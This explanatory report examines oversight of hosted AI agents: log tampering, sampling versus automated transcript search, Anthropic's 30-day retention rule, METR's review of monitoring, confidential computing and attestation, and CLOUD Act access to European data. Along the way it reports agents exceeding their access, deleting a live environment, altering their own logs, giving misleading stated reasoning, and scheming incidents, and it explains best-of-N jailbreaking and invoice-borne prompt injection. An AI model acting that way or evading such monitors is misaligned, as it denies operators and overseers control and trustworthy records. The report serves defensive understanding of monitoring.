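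A log records the commands an agent gave, but not everything those commands did. Suppose the agent runs a script that sends a file to an outside website and then prints "passed". The log will contain the script's name and the word "passed", but not the file transfer. Monitoring software in the operating system's kernel can record each file the script opened and each program it started, and the agent can't easily tamper with those records. But only the party that controls the machine can install such software. This is an advantage of a self-hosted sandbox, because the operator can compare the provider's log with its own records.

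The log's location also matters. Claude Managed Agents keeps the log outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't reach it. With the Agent SDK's default settings, an agent with command-line access could alter or delete its own transcript, perhaps by accident while clearing space. The operator can protect the record by also storing a copy elsewhere.

Some logs include the model's written reasoning. This can help a reviewer understand a mistake, but it is weaker evidence than the tool calls because the stated reason may not be what led to the action. Monitoring this reasoning is one of Ansari's 20 controls, and a second expert rated it one step less ready than he did.

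A perfect log doesn't show whether the agent's work served the operator's purpose. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that manages military supplies and works towards targets such as lower costs and faster responses. Over six months its decisions make the supply chain more fragile, and troops at the front run short of supplies when fighting starts. The agent had permission for everything it did, so a search for forbidden actions would find nothing. To catch the problem, someone would have to notice that the pattern of suppliers or spending no longer matched the strategy.

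### Reviewing more logs than people can read

An unattended agent can produce logs much faster than people can read them. If a company's agents run 500 sessions a day and each log takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for about ten people.

The company could read a random sample instead. If it reads a share $s$ of the logs and a fault occurs in $k$ sessions, the chance that at least one of those sessions is in the sample is approximately

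$$P = 1-(1-s)^k$$

With a 5% sample, the company has a 64% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 20 sessions, but only a 5% chance of catching one that occurs in a single session. Sampling is therefore good for finding recurring faults, such as a support agent regularly misstating the returns policy, but not for finding the one session in which an agent deleted a database.

Finding rare events requires an automated search of all the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much work this can take. The company searched for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

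Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. To work quickly, it used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

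Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years.

This search was easier than most because Anthropic owned the transcripts and knew what it was looking for. An operator usually has to look for problems it hasn't anticipated. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that after years of trying to detect unusual behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Handwritten lists of known warning signs had worked better. For a coding agent, such a list could include reading a file of passwords, connecting to a new host and deleting anything outside the working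 folder.

This kind of search also finds problems only after they happen. It can help an operator repair the damage and correct the agent's permissions, but it can't prevent a deletion that happened hours before the alert.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed data on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It combines interactive Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API.

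As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the study also offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Beginners may approve every step just because Claude Code asks for approval by default and they haven't changed the setting yet.

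The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

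These habits depend on someone being present. The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, so they provide little evidence about agents triggered by a timer or an error report.

The other sample may include such agents. About 73% of its tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes are probably harder to spot. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

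Claude produced these classifications, and manual checks showed that some of them recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also can't see whether customers later review an agent's work in their own software. The figures could therefore overstate or understate human involvement.

According to a later study by Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could pay close attention to each action for that long, and companies increasingly use another model to do the checking. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks the agent's proposed actions. If it blocks one, it gives a reason, and the agent can often find a safer way. The mode interrupts users in only about 7% of chats, but this figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions the classifier lets through.

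Based on its study, Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, and that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules. Still, the approval fatigue Goel describes is a good reason to think legally requiring people to click "allow" would add little safety.

### Misuse that shows only across sessions

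An operator can see all its own sessions, but some misuse is visible only when a provider compares the sessions of many customers.

One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing at least one answer. Three hundred refused requests in an hour look like an attack, even though any one of them could pass for curiosity or a misunderstanding.

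Criminals can also split an operation into jobs that each look ordinary. Someone who has stolen a company's files and is demanding a ransom might use one session to write a program that sorts documents, another to summarise the company's accounts, and a third to draft a firm but polite email about a payment.

How well a provider can connect an agent's separate requests depends on who runs the harness. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic explains that it cannot reliably group requests from customers' own agents into sessions, but can do so for Claude Code because it is Anthropic's own product. In a hosted service like Managed Agents, the provider runs the loop and stores the log, so every request already belongs to a known session and the provider has a much better view of what the agent is doing.

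An attacker can still spread the work over many accounts under false names, which Ansari lists as a threat to monitoring. Banks face a similar problem and have to check their customers' identities. Ansari thinks such checks would be harder for AI services, which receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Zero data retention removes the records that a provider needs for these comparisons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore began to require that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule to "Mythos-class" models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and to later models of similar ability that the company designates.

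The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention. They now have to allow retention in any workspace where they want to use a covered model, but can keep zero retention in the others. Nothing changed for consumers, whose prompts Anthropic already kept.

As with other data, where the records are stored depends on where the customer buys the model. With Amazon Bedrock, for example, they stay in Amazon's cloud. A customer with zero retention on Microsoft Foundry has to create a separate Azure subscription for the covered models.

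Because the rule applies to prompts, moving the harness doesn't avoid it. If a developer runs Claude Code on a laptop with a covered model, the prompts are kept for the same 30 days. The rule makes less difference for a fully hosted agent because the provider stores the transcript anyway. But if an operator deletes a session after one day, the prompts would presumably still be kept for the rest of the 30 days.

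By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access for specific reasons, such as an alert from the automated safety systems. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change. The system automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Eligible organisations can also control the encryption keys and receive records of who has accessed their data.

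Anthropic later made an exception for some organisations, which it notifies that they can use Fable with zero data retention under a separate arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Organisations with zero retention that haven't received this notice must still accept 30-day retention to use Fable.

### Confidentiality or detection

The rule is a serious problem for customers such as law firms and hospitals, which may have promised their own clients that no outside company stores their information. An agent's prompts contain the documents it reads, so 30 days of prompts could include most of a merger negotiation or many patients' records. The customer has to rely on the provider's security and internal rules to keep hackers and curious employees away from this data, which wouldn't be stored at all under zero retention. The access log helps, but a customer without the optional access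 records wouldn't know that a reviewer had opened its data.

Customers can also argue that the rule treats everyone as a suspect because of a few attackers. A hospital that refuses retention can still use Anthropic's other models without it, but they are weaker. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more than monitoring how companies train models, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology.

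However, the people an attacker harms never agreed to bear that risk for another customer's privacy. If zero retention were available to everyone for the strongest models, it would especially attract people with something to hide. Thirty days is also a fairly short time. If an attacker spread a campaign over six months, Anthropic would have only about a sixth of the unflagged records at any one time.

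Some attackers will use open-weight models on their own hardware, where no provider is watching. The rule can still matter if the models it covers are much better at the attack than open-weight models, which is why Anthropic limits the rule to those models.

OpenAI is testing a zero-retention safety system that tries to satisfy both sides by giving the company only a narrow signal about possible misuse. It protects confidentiality better than the 30-day rule, but an investigator who gets an ambiguous signal would presumably need the customer's help to find out what happened. That works well if someone has stolen the customer's login, but not if the customer is the attacker.

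For models that can do serious harm, temporarily retaining customers' data with restricted access seems justified, as long as the monitoring catches attackers. If it doesn't, customers lose confidentiality with little gain in safety.

### How well providers monitor

There is little independent evidence on how well providers monitor their customers' agents. The best outside assessment covers a related subject, how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models.

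Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Part of the argument relies on monitoring agents inside the company. Automated systems review transcripts afterwards, while sandboxes, code reviews and classifiers are meant to block some harmful actions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a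 higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report and didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions before publication.

Their finding doesn't necessarily apply to customers' agents, which Anthropic monitors under different rules and mainly for misuse. But there is no obvious reason to expect better results there, since the company knows less about what its customers are trying to do. The headings of the *Risk Report* also describe catastrophic harm from reversible threats inside the company as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from customers' use as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, although they call harm from customers' use less probable.

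Other disclosures involve gaps in coverage rather than a monitor misjudging a suspicious transcript. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The first search for the cybersecurity incidents also failed because it left out some transcripts.

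Operators can easily test for this kind of failure by putting a fake password in a test sandbox, having an agent read it and seeing whether anyone raises an alarm. They should do this even if the provider has good monitoring, because providers mainly look for dangerous misuse. They may never notice a support agent that refunds the wrong customers every day.

### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

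The EU's 2024 AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and setting prices for health insurance. Most coding agents are outside these categories. The agent that handles household claims for the Austrian insurer is probably outside them too, because the Act's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

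A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor its operation. The system's supplier and the operator that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise.

Suppose a retailer builds an agent on a hosted service to rank job applicants. Under the Act, the retailer is both the operator and the "provider" of the hiring system, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. The AI company supplies the model and has separate duties for that. The retailer therefore can't rely on an AI company's 30-day copy of the prompts to meet its own duty to keep logs for six months. If the AI company stores the session log but the retailer controls its deletion, the retailer has to make sure a clean-up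 routine doesn't delete it too early. A zero-retention contract for model requests is compatible with the Act as long as the retailer keeps adequate logs elsewhere.

People must also be able to oversee the system effectively, which means understanding its limits, recognising when it is working badly, overriding its output and stopping it. The operator must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require them to approve each tool call, but if the agent rejects 300 applicants over a weekend, a recruiter who returns on Monday has had no chance to intervene. The agent can work overnight under meaningful oversight if it only ranks applicants and no rejections go out until the recruiter has examined the ranking.

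The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's logs with a reasoned request, and the system's supplier will have to report serious incidents. The Act also places duties on makers of the largest models, which it identifies mainly by the computation used to train them. Ansari points out that this threshold does not count the computation used to run them. Authorities will therefore learn about particular systems and incidents, but they won't have a general picture of what millions of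 agents are doing.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers, journalists and civil society groups have no right to demand logs. Bollinger and colleagues investigated how much these outsiders could learn from open sources, looking for signs that an AI system was acting outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and the analysis of public information.

Evidence of what a hosted agent does can be divided into three levels, according to who has access to it. Anyone can examine open traces, such as public code and incident reports. Semi-open traces, such as network traffic patterns, require access to a platform or network. The most informative records, including session logs, are closed to anyone without internal access or legal powers.

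The researchers found that outsiders can see almost nothing of the agents a company runs in its own cloud environment. Realistically, outsiders can see more only through mistakes, such as an unprotected monitoring page, a leaked log, or an employee exposing data through an unapproved tool.

A local agent with remote inference is slightly more visible, because someone with access to the network can observe its connections to the AI company, though not their encrypted content. One expert called monitoring this traffic the most reliable detection method available. But so many developers now use these services that the traffic reveals little unless its volume or timing is extreme. If the provider runs both the harness and the model, the requests between them stay on its own infrastructure, where outsiders cannot observe them. Moving an agent to a hosted service can therefore let the provider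 see more of what it does while outsiders see less.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared online between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting round safeguards, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. This method relies on users publishing odd conversations. Companies rarely publish the logs of their internal agents, so the count can't measure how often those agents behave this way.

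Outsiders may also see the effects of an agent's actions without knowing the cause. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers could notice the failure, but an outage caused by an agent looks much like any other until someone inside the company explains it.

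The researchers propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies, that would collect public evidence and arrange access to some closed records. Existing public incident databases rely on a person noticing a problem, understanding it and deciding to report it. No government or company has committed to investigating those reports.

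## Can a customer verify a server it does not control?

A customer of a hosted agent mostly has to trust the host's account of what happens on the server. The host may promise that no employee reads the transcripts, but the customer can't go into the data centre and check. Confidential computing, a set of security features in some processors, lets the customer remotely check some of what happens on the server.

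### Protecting data in use

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit over a network, but a server has to decrypt the data to use them. A prompt is therefore readable in the server's memory while a model processes it, as *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), it could be read there by the hypervisor (the program that divides a server into virtual machines), the host's operating system, another customer on the same hardware, or someone with physical access.

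Mathematical methods can compute on encrypted data, but they are 100 to 10,000 times slower, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026). Confidential computing uses hardware instead. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. Phones protect fingerprint data in a similar way. On a server, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The host can still start and stop it, but can read its memory only in encrypted form.

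### Attestation, step by step

Encrypted memory doesn't help much if the customer can't tell whether it is switched on. A dishonest host could run an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential, or run a confidential one with software that copies every prompt. Attestation deals with both problems by providing a statement, signed by the processor, of which software is running.

Suppose the Austrian insurer wants its claims agent to read hospital letters on a rented server without the host being able to read them.

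1. **Measurement.** When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the first software it loads. This is a short string that changes if anyone alters the software. The first program then takes the fingerprint of the next one before starting it, and so on.
2. **Signature.** The insurer sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the fingerprint, using a key that the chip maker vouches for. The number stops the host from reusing an old report. The report also identifies a new encryption key whose secret half exists only inside the protected machine.
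3. **Check.** The insurer's software verifies the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
4. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the insurer sends the machine the key to the claim files, encrypted so that only this machine can read it.

The protected machine needs the key in step 4 because its own memory key is temporary. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that machines start and stop frequently, so they need a longer-lived secret to access data stored earlier.

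Step 3 works only if the insurer knows which fingerprints to expect. If the developer publishes the source code, an auditor can read it, build the program and compute the fingerprint. If the code is secret, a match proves only that the server runs the program the developer says it runs. The Canadian company Cohere sells confidential inference to businesses through its Model Vault product. It plans to release all the software that serves the model so that auditors can confirm the software doesn't log or leak data.

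### A confidential platform for agents

An agent has a harness, tools, a memory and sometimes other agents to work with, so protecting its model alone is not enough. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for trusting an agent on someone else's server. The agent's computation, including inference, memory and messages to other agents, must be isolated from the host. The customer must be able to verify everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, such as the model and the tools. Finally, enforceable rules must govern every external action, and a record must show what the agent did.

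The Omega system puts many agents and the model into one confidential virtual machine connected to a confidential GPU (the kind of chip that runs the model). The virtual machine has three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the top level measures the other software. Below it, an orchestrator starts the agents, checks their actions and keeps the log. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and have no direct network access, so every tool call must go through the orchestrator. Omega encrypts the agents' stored memory and numbers the entries, so the host can't secretly replace that memory with an older version.

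Fingerprinting and verifying the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, so Omega keeps the measurements of parts that haven't changed instead of repeating them for each task. For each new task it adds only the request, the customer's rules and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The customer receives a signed report that connects the answer to the model, the agent and the rules that produced it. The researchers used a program called Tamarin to prove that this procedure is sound, assuming the hardware works correctly.

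The time per turn was measured on web tasks, such as managing an online shopping order, with a small open-weight model running on one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

| Baseline | Omega's average time per turn |
|---|---|
| One container per agent, ordinary GPU mode | 36% longer |
| One virtual machine per agent, ordinary GPU mode | 7% longer |
| One confidential virtual machine per agent, confidential GPU mode | 5–20% shorter |

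Omega performs roughly as well as non-confidential virtual machines, which Cursor uses for its cloud agents, but substantially worse than containers, which Anthropic uses. Bodea and colleagues' claim that it matches the performance of non-confidential systems is therefore roughly true only for virtual machines. Omega outperforms separate confidential virtual machines partly because its agents start faster. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, while Omega could add an agent to a running one in about a tenth of a second.

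The researchers also ran these tests without two parts of the design, the three privilege levels and the measured start-up process, and they left out the time for computing fingerprints. They estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show whether the levels would withstand an attack.

Omega's rules can limit which tools an agent uses, with what inputs and how often. In a test with planted instructions, about 98% of attacks succeeded without the rules and none succeeded with them. But the researchers wrote a policy for each type of attack, and one policy blocked the attack only if the user refused to confirm the action. The attacks still disrupted the agent's work. The best model chose the correct tool call in 99% of normal tasks, 71% with planted instructions and 81% when the rules were also active.

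An operator can enforce similar rules without confidential computing, but with Omega the host can't secretly switch them off, and the customer can check that they are on.

This arrangement works only if the model also runs inside the protected area. If an agent in a confidential machine calls a model elsewhere, its prompts leave that area at every step. A customer using a closed model therefore needs the company running it to offer confidential inference too.

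### Apple's private servers

Apple already uses confidential inference in a consumer product, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. When it launched in 2024, it ran only on Apple's chips, and Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Users therefore had to trust Apple's signature to verify Apple's servers.

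In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including agents' use of tools. These servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that for any component that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised key shouldn't be enough to fake a report. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. It can only add entries to it, and outsiders can check cryptographically that nobody has changed the old ones.

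The user's device checks the server. Apple devices communicate only with servers whose software appears in a public log, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and Apple publishes the programs so that researchers can examine them. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the underlying software. Users still depend on Apple to approve the software, but researchers could find a version that copied users' data. Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google's servers during a summer preview.

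Apple's design also requires the servers to keep no user data after a request. A hosted agent that has to resume a long session can't follow this rule, so it would need encrypted storage like Omega's.

### Confidential GPUs in 2026

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its last three generations of data-centre GPUs: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with Hopper GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

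Measurements of how much confidential mode reduces throughput on Blackwell differ widely. Asad and Grunseid found losses of about 1–3% on well-configured servers, but 30–40% with some standard software settings. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured losses of 13–27%. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs.

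Both papers attribute the slowdown to the encrypted channel that data must pass through between the GPU and the main processor. The GPU itself calculates almost as fast as before. On Yin and Wang's server, a single program's transfers to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Standard inference software makes many small transfers and is designed to overlap them, which the encrypted channel doesn't allow. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how well the host has adapted its software.

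Large models are harder to protect because they run on several GPUs. On the Blackwell server that Yin and Wang tested, the host controls the network between the GPUs, and the customer can't yet use attestation to verify the network's software or routing. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends encryption and attestation to a whole rack of GPUs. It has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

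### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip maker, which vouches for the signature. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, argues in slides for an internet standards meeting that depending on them breaks European sovereignty. That is a fair objection to calling the technology sovereign. Still, a chip maker would need a hidden flaw or a false certificate to read the insurer's data, while an ordinary host can read them directly.

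The customer may also still have to trust the host to some extent. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs*, a study from Lancaster University, found that major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software and sometimes intervene in attestation. A customer should therefore ask which parts the attestation report covers. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wants providers to allow attestation of all the software and hardware that the customer has to trust. It advises customers to use confidential computing only when the expected benefit, given the remaining risks, exceeds the development cost.

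Attestation also doesn't reliably show which machine the customer has reached. Research led by Sardar tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying the report and diverting the connection to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's private processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack, and proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch that each machine belongs to it. This would help, but the customer would still have to trust whoever runs the building, at least to keep attackers away from the hardware. Omega's threat model excludes both physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks through signals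 such as timing).

Even perfect attestation shows only which program is running. If the claims agent follows an instruction hidden in a plumber's invoice and emails the hospital's letter to a stranger, the attestation report will still be correct. Forough and colleagues add that a model poisoned during training will also pass, because the processor measures the model in its already poisoned state.

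The protection ends when data leave the protected area. If the agent posts a claim summary in Slack or looks up a repair price on the web, the company running that service can read what the agent sends. An attested tool can extend this protection to the data it receives, but most outside services don't offer one.

### Customer-held keys, court orders and suspensions

Some customers choose a simpler protection and hold the encryption keys to their stored data themselves. The provider has to request the key whenever it needs to read the data. The customer can refuse, or destroy the key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups. This is stronger protection than managing a key that stays in the provider's system.

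Customer-held keys don't protect data while the provider is processing it. A hosted agent needs its session history for each new prompt, so the key stays in use and the provider must have readable text throughout the run. Confidential computing can protect the data during processing if the customer releases the key only to an attested machine.

The difference matters if a court orders the host to hand over data, for example under the CLOUD Act, a US law that can apply to data American companies hold abroad.

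| Protection | Order for stored data | Order for data in use | Suspended service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with the host's own keys | No help | No help | No help |
| Customer-held keys | Helps while the customer withholds the key | No help | No help |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Helps if the host never receives the storage key | Helps if the host can't change the trusted software unnoticed | No help |

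Even with confidential computing, the host could hand over records of when the agent ran, how much data it moved and which addresses it contacted. If the order goes to the company that writes the agent's software, that company might have to release a version that copies the data. Attestation would reveal the change only if the customer checks new versions before accepting them. Neither protection covers an order to the operator of an outside tool that has already received the data in readable form.

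None of this guarantees that an agent keeps running. Forough and colleagues point out that a host can refuse to start a confidential machine, slow it down or shut it off. If the host suspended the insurer's account, the claim files would stay secret, but the insurer couldn't reach them on that host either. Holding the key would help only if the insurer had a recent copy of the files elsewhere. Attestation can also add a point of failure, because a machine that can't get its report verified won't receive the key it needs to start work.

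## What can a foreign government reach or switch off?

If an American company runs an agent, two risks remain even when the agent's data is stored in Europe. A US court can order the company to hand over the data, and the US government can order it to stop serving the customer. The customer may never learn about a disclosure order, but will notice within minutes if its agent stops working.

### Who has to obey a US disclosure order

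In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft refused to hand them over because it stored them in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Before the court ruled, Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The Act requires a provider to hand over customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

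The Act extends an older law on companies that offer communication, storage or computing services, which very probably covers a hosted agent service that stores its customers' transcripts. "Control" is the broadest of the three terms, because a company can control data that it doesn't physically hold. If an American company can require its Irish subsidiary to send it a file, a US court can generally order the American company to do so. Storing data outside the US therefore doesn't protect the customers of American companies, as William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* explains. A European company can also come under the Act if it does enough business in the US for American courts to have jurisdiction over it, though an order would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property there.

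The Austrian insurer with the claims agent therefore couldn't put the hospital's letter out of US investigators' reach by choosing a European storage region, since Anthropic and Amazon are both American. If the insurer kept the only copy on its own servers and had no American parent or business in the US, the investigators would normally have to ask the Austrian authorities for help.

US investigators generally need a warrant to read the content of a file or message on a provider's servers. A judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe that the content contains evidence of a crime. For some account records, such as a customer's name and payment details, a subpoena is enough. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person. Congress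 was debating Section 702 again in May 2026.

### How a provider can object

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order that is too broad. The CLOUD Act also gives it 14 days to object if the customer is a foreigner living outside the US and disclosure could break another country's law. This second objection applies only if that country has an agreement with the US under the Act, as the UK and Australia do. The EU and the US began negotiating one in 2019.

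Until such an agreement is in force, a provider that wants to protect an Austrian customer has to rely on an older principle called comity, under which courts take other countries' laws into account. The judge can still order disclosure after weighing, for example, how important the data are to the investigation, whether investigators could get them another way and what penalty the provider would face abroad.

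European law can forbid a provider to obey a US order. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which US investigators ask European authorities to obtain the data. The article still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds, but these are hard to apply to a foreign criminal investigation. A provider that obeys a US order without a valid ground risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it disobeys, a US court can punish it for contempt.

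Article 48 can't stop a US judge from issuing an order, but it gives the provider a stronger argument about comity and a financial reason to contest it. How much this helps depends on whether the judge believes a European regulator would impose the fine. The article covers only personal data, so it wouldn't protect the source code in the billing repair. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU.

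### The legal basis for sending data to the US

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets European companies send personal data to American companies that have joined it, because the European Commission decided in July 2023 that US law protects such data adequately. It doesn't exempt those American companies from US court orders, so a European company can comply fully with the rules on transfers and still have its data disclosed.

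The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier frameworks, in 2015 and 2020, because US surveillance did not meet European standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the current one, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to National Law Review, the court appears to have assessed US law as it stood in July 2023, so its judgment offers little reassurance about changes since then. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), and the Court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

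If Latombe wins, companies that rely on the framework will need another legal basis, usually standard contractual clauses and their own assessment of US surveillance law. An insurer that sends prompts to the US will have to redo a lot of paperwork, but the CLOUD Act's reach will stay the same.

### What the cloud companies told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. PPC Land reports that the senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's explicit permission. He said he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he explained that Microsoft checks every request carefully but can refuse only those that are formally unfounded. The company also wants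 to tell the customer about a request, but must first ask the US authorities for permission.

The answer only described American law, and any lawyer for an American cloud company would have had to say much the same. Politicians and journalists treated it as a confession.

In May 2026 a similar inquiry in the other chamber, the National Assembly, chaired by Latombe, questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon's AWS together. Their representatives all testified under oath, and their main defence was that disclosure hardly ever happens (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

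Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft contests every request in court and has never handed over data from a European public administration. She knew of one case involving a private company in the past three years, but didn't say where the company was. Arnaud David of AWS cited its twice-yearly transparency reports, according to which no request had led AWS to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the US. Google's representative said that US law restricts what the company can publish about FISA requests, so its report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

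Latombe asked whether AWS's reports include requests that come with a demand for secrecy, and David said they cover every type of request. Latombe later said he didn't see how a company could publish an exact count if some requests are secret. The companies may be counting different things, though outsiders can't check this. A range for all FISA requests could include ones about people's private email accounts, while AWS mostly serves organisations.

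The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over data once a judge had approved the request and all appeals had failed. Google's representative said that it obeys the courts of every country where it operates. Microsoft and AWS described how they contest requests and how encryption prevents them from reading the data. Chatelain took these answers to mean yes, and she was right about the law. Encryption is an obstacle to obtaining stored files, but much less of one when an agent is running.

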